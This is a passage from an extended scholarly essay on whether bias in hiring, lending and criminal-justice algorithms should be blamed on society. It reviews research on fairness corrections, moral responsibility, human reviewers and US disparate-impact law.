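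An investigator who finds that a company hires fewer women can check the possible causes. The hiring program may use gender directly, or it may predict badly. The company may have set it to predict something that puts women at a disadvantage, or given it information that does. Any part of the gap that these causes don't explain comes from differences that arose before anyone applied, such as worse schools. These checks give the mirror argument a way to find out how much of a gap came from society and how much from the choices of the people who built the program, which the argument usually lacks.

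Kleinberg and colleagues oppose leaving biased models alone. They write that "we need safeguards against the biases of the people who built them", and they want the law to require builders to keep the training data and every other component for inspection. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

One of their examples also counts against the premise that bias should be corrected where it originates. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able white ones. With invented numbers, white students whose letters score 7 out of 10 might average 3.2 in college, and Black students with the same score 3.5. An algorithm that doesn't use race predicts the same grade for both groups, and so underrates the Black students. An algorithm that uses race learns that a 7 predicts higher grades for Black students, and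 corrects for the difference. The bias began with the teachers, but a college can remove its effect on admissions without changing how they write letters. This works only if the college grades are fair, because the correction is based on them.

They also expect large gains from better prediction alone. In research on New York defendants awaiting trial, an algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk people well enough that courts could jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten jail inmates, so they would benefit most. The 42% estimate assumes that judges would follow the predictions, which they might not.

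### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the problem is prediction itself. "All prediction functions like a mirror", she writes, because it assumes that the future will repeat the past unless somebody intervenes. She writes about criminal justice, where courts predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. If Black people were arrested more often in the past, accurate predictions of arrest will be higher for them. A judge who relies on experience also projects the past forward, but less clearly, because the evidence is anecdotal.

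For this reason she rejects the usual remedies. Removing race and everything that correlates with it can't eliminate the disparity without damaging the prediction. Going back to human judgment only makes the inequality harder to see. Equalising the predictions also does harm, which she illustrates with a study by the criminologist Richard Berk. He adjusted juvenile justice data so that an algorithm predicted violent rearrests at the same rate for Black and white juveniles. The algorithm then missed 98% of such rearrests among Black juveniles and 92% among white ones. Black juveniles had more of these arrests to begin with, and most violent crime occurs within racial groups, so the missed cases would fall more heavily on Black victims. These extreme figures come from a single adjustment and don't show that every correction does as much harm.

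Mayson wants courts to change what they predict and how they respond. If courts care about serious crime but the data don't fairly represent who commits it, they have no basis for predicting it, and they shouldn't predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. If the data are fair, courts should address inequality through their response to risk. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could arrange transport instead of jailing them. The same unequal scores would then lead courts to give Black defendants more help instead of more punishment.

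Her argument is strongest against people who expect a statistical adjustment to undo the history behind the data. It is a weaker reason to leave a particular model alone, since a model that exaggerates the pattern in its data reflects it poorly by her own standard. Her remedy also doesn't require waiting for society to change. A court can decide how to treat high-risk defendants, and a developer can refuse to predict arrests when the client needs to know about violence.

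### "ML systems are biased when data is biased"

In June 2020 the dispute became a public quarrel over PULSE, a program that turns blurry photographs into sharp ones. It turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. It also gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". In tweets reproduced by The Gradient, he explained that PULSE was trained on mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

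LeCun described a fault that developers could correct, since researchers had assembled the collection of photographs and other researchers had chosen to use it. Taken literally, his claim therefore differs from the mirror argument. *Representing the Underrepresented* summarises his position as the view that biased datasets can be fixed. Timnit Gebru, who then led Google's work on ethical AI, disagreed that the data alone explained the bias and referred him to a tutorial she had given. In a talk quoted by Last Week in AI, she said that fairness "is about society as well", and that engineers can't shy away from this.

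Many critics heard LeCun's remark as an excuse, because blaming the data leaves out the people who selected it, tested the program and released it. The sociologist Mike Zajko discusses the episode in *Conservative AI and social inequality* and warns that talk of biased data can "deflect responsibility and defend the enterprise" by placing the source of bias outside AI. It also mattered that the exchange took place during worldwide protests against racism, and that LeCun hadn't acknowledged the many scholars, several of them Black, who had already looked beyond data. His defenders took the remark as a technical explanation of one program, and Zajko notes that people on Twitter were using "bias" in very different senses.

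David Ha, a researcher at Google, raised the technical objection that as long as researchers measure progress on biased data, the systems they design will reflect that bias too. For instance, if the standard test of a face program uses mostly white faces, researchers will tend to keep the designs that work best on white faces. Retraining the program on pictures from Senegal might then not be enough.

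On June 25 LeCun wrote that he was sorry that the way he had communicated "became the story". Gebru replied that it became the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization", as Synced (2020) reported. Gebru, who had criticized the technical explanation, was the one who brought up society, and she did so to hold engineers responsible for more.

### Debiasing as a distraction

Zajko has a section called "Debiasing society", but he means something much more ambitious than the people who use that idea to defend a model. He calls most work on AI conservative because it preserves the existing social order, whatever its authors' politics. A developer who removes bias from a system usually accepts the institution that uses it. Zajko points out that predatory lenders could target everyone equally in a world without bias. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter prompted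 by the quarrel over PULSE, also uses lending to argue that completely unbiased data can lead to biased outcomes.

He draws on several other critics. Anna Lauren Hoffmann complains that researchers look for a discrete faulty mechanism and dismiss any discrimination without one as "someone else's problem". She also thinks that focusing on disadvantaged groups diverts attention from the arrangements that give other groups their advantages. Andrew Selbst and colleagues call it "a category error" to treat fairness as a property that technology can have apart from its social context. Ben Green objects that AI projects pursue "rough proxies" for social good, such as less crime. If the police are a source of injustice, giving them a more accurate tool can do harm.

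The claim that debiasing has little effect on the larger inequalities is plausible. Zajko's example is Canada, where Indigenous people have had inferior schooling, health care and basic infrastructure for generations. An unprejudiced hiring program could stop an employer from rejecting an applicant for her ethnicity, but it couldn't give her the education she missed. The claim that debiasing also distracts people from those inequalities has less support. It implies that attention to algorithms reduces attention to schools or wages, but Zajko bases it on how researchers write about bias, not on evidence about what governments or voters do.

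The structural critics also don't conclude that models should stay as they are. Zajko wants developers to build systems that work against inequality, and sometimes to refuse to build a system at all. He would remove automated decisions from some processes. He and Kleinberg and colleagues offer little support to a company that quotes the slogan "debias society" to avoid changing its product.

### Acting justly in the meantime

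The survey *Fairness Testing* contains the simplest reply to the society-first position, that people can work on both society and models. An engineer who spends a month correcting a hiring program would probably not otherwise have spent it reforming school funding. The two remedies compete mainly if executives or legislators treat a corrected model as proof that the problem is solved. Those executives and legislators can avoid this by reporting the remaining inequality alongside the correction.

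Waiting for social reform also takes too long. A reform that improves schools for five-year-olds needs at least 13 years to reach 18-year-old job applicants, while a large employer's program may reject thousands of people this month. Those rejections add to the inequality that the next reform has to address. The experiments with skewed image searches suggest that models can also influence the society they learn from.

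Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which is about the principles a perfectly just society would follow, from non-ideal theory, which is about how people should act in an unjust one. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton applied this distinction to machine learning in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020). They argue that many fairness methods take a feature of a just world, such as equal hiring rates, and force a model's output to match it. But copying one feature of a just world doesn't necessarily make the real one more just, much as leaving doors unlocked wouldn't rid a town of thieves.

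Fazelpour and Lipton want anyone who proposes a correction to ask how the inequality arose, what the particular decision-maker is responsible for, and what the correction would do. This partly supports the mirror argument, because the origin of a bias matters to the choice of remedy. But it rules out the inference from "society caused this" to "the bank has nothing to do", since a bank in an unjust society still has to decide whom to lend to.

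### When equal lending hurts borrowers

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined what a correction does to the people it is meant to help. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

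which is positive only if p is above two thirds. The bank is more cautious, because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. Its expected profit is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, so it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers between 67% and 80% would gain from loans that the bank won't give them.

A hypothetical example shows how a fairness rule can help and then harm. A disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 are 90% likely to repay, 20 are 70% likely and 60 are 40% likely. The larger group has about 456 applicants, to match the simulation's population shares of 18% and 82%. Of these, 70% are 90% likely to repay and the rest are poor risks.

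| Loans to the disadvantaged group | Average change in the group's scores | Bank's profit from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40 | +12 | 0 |
| 70 | −6 | −60 |

Without regulation, the bank makes 20 loans to the disadvantaged group. If a regulator requires equal lending rates, the bank could lend to 40% of each group, which would be best for the disadvantaged group. But it would have to refuse about 137 good customers in the larger group, and its profit would fall by 78. Lending to 70% of each group reduces profit by only 70, so the bank chooses that rate. Thirty people in the disadvantaged group then get loans they will probably not repay, and the group's average score falls. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the less it costs the bank to meet the rule this way.

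Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with American credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but a rule that equalised lending only among people who would repay did not. That rule and maximising profit had similar effects on their scores. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was so cautious that neither fairness rule led to harmful lending. Fairness rules also do better if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, because some of the loans it judges to be bad are then good.

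These results count against a particular rule, but they don't show that banks should be left to maximise profit. In the example, maximising profit denied loans to 20 people who would have benefited on average. Liu and colleagues suggest instead raising the group's scores as far as possible within a limit on the bank's lost profit. With a large enough limit, the bank would make the 40 loans. To do this, the bank would need a good model of how loans affect borrowers. The simulation's model is simple, as it covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

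*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies borrowers who come back for a second loan. It compares lending policies that give more or less weight to fairness, judging each by the population it produces. It finds that a somewhat fairer policy can end up better for one side and no worse for the other. For example, a bank might lend to people just below its break-even point. It gains later because those who repay return as safer customers, and it can turn away those who default. On the same credit data, when the bank counted only the results of loans it made, a fairer policy was better for one side and no worse for the other than policies that gave fairness little or no weight.

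The two simulations are compatible. Borrowers gain when their chance of repaying is above two-thirds, so lending to people slightly below 80% still helps them, whereas equal rates in the example extended loans to people with a 40% chance. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that if a lender measures success by correct predictions, its results can improve when borrowers default, because their scores collapse and they become easier to classify as bad risks.

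### Fair rankings and the people who read them

A corrected model may also have little effect if the people who use it are biased. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested this with 1,079 online workers acting as employers. Each saw lists of ten candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and chose four in order of preference. Every list had seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom. A fair ranking algorithm moved the women up to second, fourth and sixth place.

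For jobs helping people move house, the choices were as follows:

| Order of the list | Women among first choices | Women among all four choices |
|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit's order | 10.3% | 23.3% |
| Random order | 22.0% | 27.3% |
| Fair ranking | 27.7% | 28.5% |

The fair ranking nearly tripled women's share of first choices but raised their share of all choices by only about five percentage points. It mostly moved women up in the order of employers' choices, which matters much more if an employer has one vacancy than if it has four. A random order produced most of the improvement, so much of the original disadvantage came from the site's ranking rather than from the employers.

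Some of the bias came from the employers. Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders on the profiles and changed nothing else. With the fair ranking, men in the women's places received 30.9% of the choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for the women. For shopping jobs, employers favored women, who received 32.9% compared with 28.7% for the men. The candidates' experience also mattered. For moving jobs, the fair ranking raised women's share of all choices from 11.9% to 21.6% when their experience was similar to the men's, but only from 16.5% to 18.4% when the men had completed far more jobs. An algorithm can make a woman more visible to employers, but it can't give her the experience she lacks, and she may lack it because earlier customers passed her over.

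The online workers were choosing for an imaginary company, so no one was actually hired. LinkedIn had earlier tried the same kind of ranking on real users, but according to Sühr and colleagues, the published evaluation covered business results, not whether outcomes became more equal. The lending studies are simulations. This research shows how a correction can succeed or fail, but not how often corrections help real applicants and borrowers.

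### What changing society would mean in hiring

A proposal to debias society has to specify who would do what. In hiring, some of the work falls to governments, which decide how to fund schools and can pay for the reserved training places that Poe and El Mestari prefer to equal hiring rates. Other causes of unequal hiring lie partly in the home. Zajko notes that equal access to paid work makes little difference if women are still expected to do most of the unpaid work. Governments could respond with affordable childcare and employers with predictable hours, but couples would also have to divide the unpaid work differently, which regulators can't order them to do.

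Employers can make other changes themselves, in months rather than decades. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research finding that implicit bias has the most influence when people decide without a fixed structure. A company could therefore ask every applicant the same questions, score the answers by the same rules, and drop requirements that the job doesn't need. Regulators could send employers matched résumés with different names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, and investigate companies that respond unequally.

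These measures address different parts of the gap. Structured interviews can help the 30 qualified women in the earlier example get a fair hearing, but they won't raise that number to 60. Better training might do that after some years. Neither measure will fix a program that has already learned from past decisions to mark women down, so somebody also has to correct or replace the program.

An employer that blames society is also part of it. A hiring program often learns from the company's records of whom its managers interviewed, hired and promoted. If those managers favoured men, the bias began inside the company, so even someone who insists on treating every bias at its source would have to start there.

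## Moral responsibility for decisions that reproduce social bias

Suppose an employer buys a program to screen job applications. The developer trains it on ten years of the employer's records, in which managers rated women lower than men who did equally good work, so the program learns to rank women lower. A human reviewer then chooses whom to interview from the top of the list, so a well-qualified woman further down doesn't get an interview.

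The third premise of the mirror argument is that fault lies where the bias originates. Here it would lie with the managers, or with the society that taught them to undervalue women. Some of those managers have retired, and none has seen this woman's application. If the premise is right, the people who built, bought and used the program did nothing wrong.

### Cause, blame and repair

Moral responsibility for a biased decision involves three questions that can have different answers: who caused the bias, who is to blame for passing it on, and who has to repair the damage. If a dairy delivers spoiled milk and a café serves it, the dairy caused the problem. The café is also to blame if its staff knew or should have known the milk was spoiled. Even if they couldn't have known, the café owes the customer a refund.

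The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that people are to blame for a harm if their actions caused it and those actions were faulty. Helen Nissenbaum used his account in 1996 to explain why computers make blame hard to assign. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to the subject. The managers in the screening case meet both conditions. The developer may meet them too, since a program that predicted sales figures instead of managers' ratings might have ranked the woman higher. Neither condition limits blame to the first person in the chain, and the developer's carelessness doesn't make the managers less blameworthy.

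How much blame people deserve depends on what they knew and could control, which has little to do with who acted first. Someone could argue that the developer only passed on what the managers wrote, as a postman delivers an insulting letter. But the postman is innocent because he isn't allowed to open the letter and has no say in what it contains. The developer can read the managers' ratings, choose something else to predict, and compare how the program ranks women and men before selling it. Ignorance might once have been an excuse, but researchers have been publishing evidence of learned bias for a decade.

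Repair is a separate question from blame. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being accountable, which means stepping forward to answer for a harm, from being liable, which means compensating the victim. Some legal systems impose strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour this for harms that many people produce together, because otherwise the victims bear the cost of "bad luck". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook other things that responsible people owe, such as an explanation. An employer that is not to blame for the ranking could still owe the woman a fresh reading of her application.

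### How blame gets lost

Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop people from answering for harm done with computers. The first, "many hands," is that many people contribute to a system. In the screening case they include the managers, the developer's engineers and the employer's personnel staff. The developer may also have started from a language model that another company trained for general use. If that model already linked leadership with men, its maker can say it never meant the model for hiring, and the developer can say it didn't train the model.

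The second barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because even a good model makes some mistakes. They imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, its engineers can say they expected a 6% error rate. If it performs worse in use than in testing, they can call that a bug. In both cases, nobody answers to the patient. The developer of a program that ranks applicants could say that every ranking puts some good applicants too low, which is true but doesn't explain why so many of those applicants are women.

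People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing. Sometimes people blame the mathematics instead. When critics accused Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, of racial bias, it pointed to a measure of fairness that showed none and said that different measures conflict. They do conflict, but someone still chose which measure to satisfy.

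Her last barrier is ownership without liability. A company can claim its program as a trade secret, which keeps outside auditors from examining it, and use its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the program does.

"Society" can serve as a scapegoat in much the same way. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who argues that accountability requires a forum, meaning someone who can demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. A rejected applicant can question the employer, but she has no forum in which to question society. *Conservative AI and social inequality* similarly criticizes developers who blame biased data. Many people objected to Yann LeCun's 2020 remark for the same reason.

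Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful about attributing unfairness to biased data. They point out that computer scientists could have dismissed unfairness as a bug or as an inherent property of machine learning, but most blamed the data and then tried to develop training methods that would cope with it. Saying that the records are biased is therefore an excuse if the developer changes nothing, but it can also be the first step in fixing the program.

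Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, argue that this kind of evasion is a wrong in itself. They define agency laundering as obscuring one's moral responsibility by handing a task to a technology or process and letting that stop others from demanding an account of the results. Using a screening program doesn't have to involve laundering. An employer remains answerable if it can tell the woman what the program was trained to predict and will look at her application again. If it only tells her "the system ranked you 160th", it has used the program to avoid a question it would otherwise have had to answer.

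### Keeping people answerable

Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the 2016 draft that recommended awareness over blindness, thinks none of this confusion is inevitable. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2020) argues that people always build AI on purpose, even when part of the process is automatic. Somebody chooses the learning method and the data, and decides how to test the program and when it is good enough to release. Developers can easily document all of these decisions, and Bryson would treat failing to do so as negligence.

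She rejects the excuse that nobody can follow the inner workings of a complex model. Company auditors look for records or witnesses showing that people followed the proper procedures, without asking how employees' brains work, and they could do the same for a screening program. The applicant can ask whether anyone compared the model's rankings of women and men without knowing what every number in it does.

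Bryson also opposes holding the AI itself accountable. Laws work largely by deterring people, who fear prison and the loss of their standing. A programmer can write a program that prints "Don't put me in jail!", but the program won't fear jail. If the law held AI responsible, its owners could use it as "the ultimate shell company", which would take the blame and have nothing to lose.

Her position is a problem for the mirror argument because she accepts so much of it. She agrees that some learned stereotypes reflect present conditions, such as the fact that most programmers are men, but adds that people have at least implicitly agreed to change some of those conditions. A program can't learn of that agreement from employment data or ordinary word use, so somebody has to supply it. An employer that has promised to treat women fairly and then trains a program on its old ratings has left that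 promise out of the program.

Documentation can record that an engineer chose managers' ratings as the target in March and that a director approved the release in June, but judging whether they were wrong to do so also requires a view about what they owed the applicants.

### The duty not to compound injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has proposed such a view. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, sets aside the duties to build a just society and to compensate victims, and asks how people should treat a victim of injustice who comes to them for a job, a loan or an insurance policy. Her argument has four premises:

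1. Past injustice leaves people with disadvantages, such as poor training, low pay or undeservedly bad ratings.
2. Someone who takes an injustice or its immediate effects as a reason to treat the victim worse, and thereby deepens the harm, bears some responsibility for the added harm. Hellman calls this compounding the injustice.
3. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh this one.
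4. Organisations that make decisions from data about people often compound injustice.

It follows that these organisations have a moral reason to decide differently, even if they had no part in the original injustice.

Hellman supports the second and third premises with the example of Amy, a woman whose partner has abused her. Abuse victims are more likely to die within the year, so a life insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more. The insurer didn't assault her, but it uses the assault to set her price. Hellman thinks this should make the insurer hesitate, and hopes her readers will share the intuition.

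Hellman's second example is closer to the screening case. Aliyah went to a school that was poor because the state distributed money unjustly, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills, not because of the school she attended. Hellman still holds the employer partly responsible for deepening the injustice because it chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them, though she holds it less responsible than the state.

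The duty has limits. Hellman thinks it should stop insurers from charging Amy more, but in hiring it may help only applicants who are slightly less qualified than their competitors. She also notes that if only one insurer spread the cost of Amy's risk over all its customers, it could lose them to cheaper rivals, so a law may be needed to make all insurers do the same. According to a 2015 article she cites, 42 American states had laws against at least some insurance discrimination of this kind.

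Hellman's fourth premise applies to both statistical and societal bias. In the screening case as described so far, the managers' ratings are wrong, so more accurate data would remove the problem. But if the managers had rated everyone fairly, and women scored lower because earlier employers had denied them training, a more accurate program would only pass on the injustice more reliably.

Choosing different data may not prevent a model from compounding injustice. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because discrimination has held down the pay of Black applicants. The lender switches to credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination at work may have affected all three. A developer who wants to avoid compounding injustice has to search for predictors that past injustice has affected less.

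An employer rarely knows for certain that injustice caused a gap. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason gets stronger as the injustice becomes more likely.

### Eidelson's objections

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Eidelson agrees with Hellman that even perfectly accurate selection can be morally wrong, but doubts that it is wrong because it compounds injustice. He thinks other moral concerns explain her examples.

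Amy was already badly off through no fault of her own, and the insurer made her worse off. That seems bad whatever caused her situation. If an inherited illness had shortened her life expectancy instead, many people would feel much the same about the higher price. Hellman partly concedes this when she describes a prisoner, Brett, whose chances of parole fall because his father and brother committed crimes, and leaves open whether there is also a duty not to compound misfortune.

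A second concern is that the insurer may seem to accept domestic violence by treating it as one more variable to profit from. Eidelson tests this explanation with a wealthy woman who has recently moved to America from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black applicants that holds only because of racism in America. The rejection doesn't deepen any earlier injustice to her, yet it seems wrong in the same way.

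Eidelson's main objection concerns ordinary criteria of merit. Suppose a parole board uses a personality test that predicts violence, and a prisoner scores badly because his parents abused him. The board would want to know about violent tendencies even in a world without child abuse, so it isn't making use of the abuse. Eidelson compares this with a case Hellman accepts, in which someone opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery. The new shopkeeper adds to the harm of the robbery, but doesn't compound the injustice unless the robbery or its effects were the reason for opening there. Eidelson sees no moral difference between the shopkeeper and the parole board, since neither has any interest in the original wrong.

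He would base the case against such decisions on their future effects. When opportunities follow a visible pattern of race or gender, employers come to expect less of the disadvantaged group and its members have less reason to invest in skills, which confirms the employers' expectation. Social segregation makes this worse, because people find jobs and learn about careers through friends and relatives who face the same obstacles. Selecting the best-qualified applicants tends to preserve the pattern, so employers have a reason to depart from that practice. This reason would be just as strong if the pattern had come about innocently.

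The two accounts cover different people. A height requirement that excludes most women preserves a pattern of inequality, but it doesn't compound an injustice, because women's shorter height doesn't result from injustice. If Aliyah's brother went to the same underfunded school, Hellman's duty covers him too, whether or not his rejection fits such a pattern. Eidelson's approach also depends on results, so he would prefer strict lending criteria if looser ones left the disadvantaged group worse off, as equal lending rates did in the simulation by Liu and colleagues.

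Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, finds problems with her formulation of that duty and proposes several amendments. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that, on some versions of the duty, algorithm-assisted decisions rarely violate it.

Eidelson's parole example persuades me that the duty doesn't apply to every criterion that injustice has affected. But the example doesn't carry over to the original screening case, because a rating that a manager lowered out of prejudice doesn't measure merit. If the ratings are accurate but earlier employers denied women training, the two authors disagree about whom the employer would wrong by relying on the ranking alone, but both think it has a reason to look further. Eidelson's account is the stronger objection to the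 mirror argument's third premise, because on his view, whether the employer should act doesn't depend on how the inequality arose.

### Shared responsibility and who pays

The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that some injustices have no culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who is about to become homeless because she can't find an affordable flat near her work. Her landlord, the letting agents and her employer may all have followed the law and treated her politely. Young argues that blame fits such cases badly because it looks backwards and singles out wrongdoers. In her view, the people whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust structure share a forward-looking responsibility to change it together. How much each person should do depends partly on their power to change the structure and on how much they benefit from it.

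Young's account gives a better argument for debiasing society than the mirror argument does, because it explains why the public has work to do even if no voter ever discriminated against anyone. But the employer is still responsible under this account, since an employer that decides who gets interviewed has more power over hiring than most people do and may have benefited from underpaying women. Shared responsibility also doesn't replace blame for people who acted wrongly, such as the managers in the screening case.

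When responsibility for correcting bias is shared, everyone may wait for someone else to act. In her foreword to Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep neglecting a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to help correct an injustice, must eventually deserve blame for it. Her objection applies to a developer who hears every year that its program ranks women too low and agrees that society needs to change, but keeps selling the program without fixing it.

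Someone also has to pay to correct the program. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes narrow, middle and broad views of equal opportunity. The narrow view is that decision-makers should treat people alike if they are similarly qualified at the time of the decision. The middle view adds that they should sometimes give the same treatment to people who seem less qualified because of unfair circumstances. The broad view is that society as a whole should give people of equal ability and ambition equal prospects over their lives.

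Suppose accurate records show that a woman needs three months of extra training, at a cost of £6,000, to do the job as well as the man ranked above her. On the narrow view, the employer may hire the man and owes her nothing. On the middle view, it should pay at least part of the £6,000, though a small firm could reasonably pay less than a large one. On the broad view, the government should have made sure she got the training years ago, at taxpayers' expense. As in Hellman's point about insurers, if only one employer pays, its competitors gain an advantage, which is a reason to require all employers to pay or to subsidise the training.

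The original program was wrong on all three views, because it ranked women below men who were no better qualified. Even on the narrowest view, the employer must correct the ratings, so it can't object that it is being held responsible for society's failings.

### What each approach asks of the people involved

The proposed remedies divide the work in the original screening case differently. Roughly, they would ask the following:

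| | Mirror argument | Debiasing the representation | Correcting behaviour | Changing institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who wrote the ratings | Rate women fairly from now on | Help find out which ratings are wrong | Give reasons for ratings that others can check | Train and promote women on equal terms |
| Developer | Reproduce the records accurately | Remove gender associations and test what remains | Build rules for fair ranking into the program and test them | Consider whether to build the program at all |
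| Employer | Deal with prejudiced managers | Test the corrected program on its own applicants | Decide what counts as fair treatment and enforce it | Change job requirements and pay for training |
| Reviewer | Trust the ranking if it matches the records | Look out for proxies for gender | Override rankings that break the rules | Report unequal results to those who can act on them |
| Public | Oppose prejudice and unequal schooling | Press for independent tests | Take part in deciding the rules | Support reform of schools, childcare and work |

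Only the mirror argument leaves this week's ranking unchanged. The obligations it places on the managers and the public are reasonable, but meeting them won't get the woman's application read. The argument also doesn't excuse the employer in this case, because the employer's own managers wrote the biased ratings.

Anyone who corrects a program has to answer for the standard they correct it towards, a burden that the mirror argument avoids. Suppose an audit finds that managers rated women half a point too low on a five-point scale, and the developer adds half a point to every woman's score. A man who drops from 39th to 41st place, and so misses an interview, can ask why. The developer can reply that his old place depended on an error. If the developer had added a full point, that reply would justify only half of the increase. The other half would need another justification, such as Hellman's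 duty or Eidelson's concern about patterns, and the man might reasonably reject both.

Even the half point is an average, so some managers may have rated women fairly. The correction would then give the women they rated an advantage over equally good men. The developer is also responsible for corrections that backfire, as hard debiasing did in the test on biographies.

A developer who keeps the old ratings because that seems safer is still choosing a standard, so the woman in 160th place is entitled to ask the same question as the man in 41st. If critics demanded reasons only from developers who correct their programs, they would reward others for leaving biased programs alone.

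### The human reviewer as a safeguard

Employers often answer worries about automated screening by saying that a human reviewer makes the final decision. This makes the reviewer seem responsible for any bias that gets through, but whether that is fair depends on how much the reviewer can do about it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in highly automated systems and found that people with little control over a system still took most of the blame when it failed. Elish (2019) discusses a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, after which the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as MIT Technology Review quotes her. Cooper and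 colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which manufacturers blame users for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear or misleading.

Experiments on hiring suggest that human reviewers are a weak safeguard. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and memberships to suggest that candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. People who worked without AI, or with an AI without racial bias, chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in some conditions up to 90% of the time.

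The participants took this bias from the recommendations, since it was absent when they worked alone. They sometimes did so even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. Taking an Implicit Association Test before screening made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status, a modest gain compared with the AI's effect. The experiment concerned race and its participants made hypothetical choices, so the numbers may differ for professional recruiters judging women and men. But in the experiment by Sühr and colleagues, the order of the list had a similar influence on choices between women and men.

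A careful reviewer would still have trouble noticing the bias. Suppose the program recommends interviews for 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. A reviewer who sees the results for 20 men and 20 women will find, on average, that it recommended six men and four women. Even if the program treated both groups alike, a difference of two or more would appear by chance more than half the time. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the program would recommend about 300 men and 200 women, and a gap that large would almost never appear by chance. The employer and the developer can see those totals, but the reviewer usually can't.

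The program's explanations of its rankings may not reveal bias, since race and gender never appeared in the reasoning of the biased models that Karvonen and Marks tested. And a reviewer who reads only the top 40 of 200 applications can't notice that a woman in 160th place was ranked unfairly, however careful the reviewer is.

An employer that wants reviewers to catch mistakes has to make that possible. It could have them judge a sample of applications, including some from the bottom of the list, before they see the ranking, and give them the time and authority to overrule the program. It could also check the totals itself every month. A reviewer who ignored clear evidence under those conditions would deserve blame, but one who has two minutes per application and sees only the applicants the program selected deserves very little. Most of the responsibility then stays with the people who designed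 the job that way.

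## Legal responsibility: what discrimination law and AI rules require

The woman in 160th place may deserve a fresh look at her application, but she can get compensation from the employer or the developer only if one of them broke a law. Moral blame usually depends on what people knew and could control, but much of discrimination law is based on results, so employers and developers have less room to argue that the data only reflects society.

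### Discrimination without intent

American law recognises two forms of discrimination at work. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that applies to everyone but excludes one group far more than another, without a good enough business reason. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate.

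The Supreme Court established disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company had openly kept Black workers in the labour department of a North Carolina power station, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. When the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, the company dropped that policy and used a high school diploma and two aptitude tests to decide who could enter the better departments. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

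Griggs is about as close as the Court has come to ruling on the mirror argument. The Court acknowledged that Black workers had received an inferior education in segregated schools, which Duke Power didn't run. The company still lost because it couldn't show that its requirements measured ability to do the work. White employees without diplomas had been doing the same jobs well for years.

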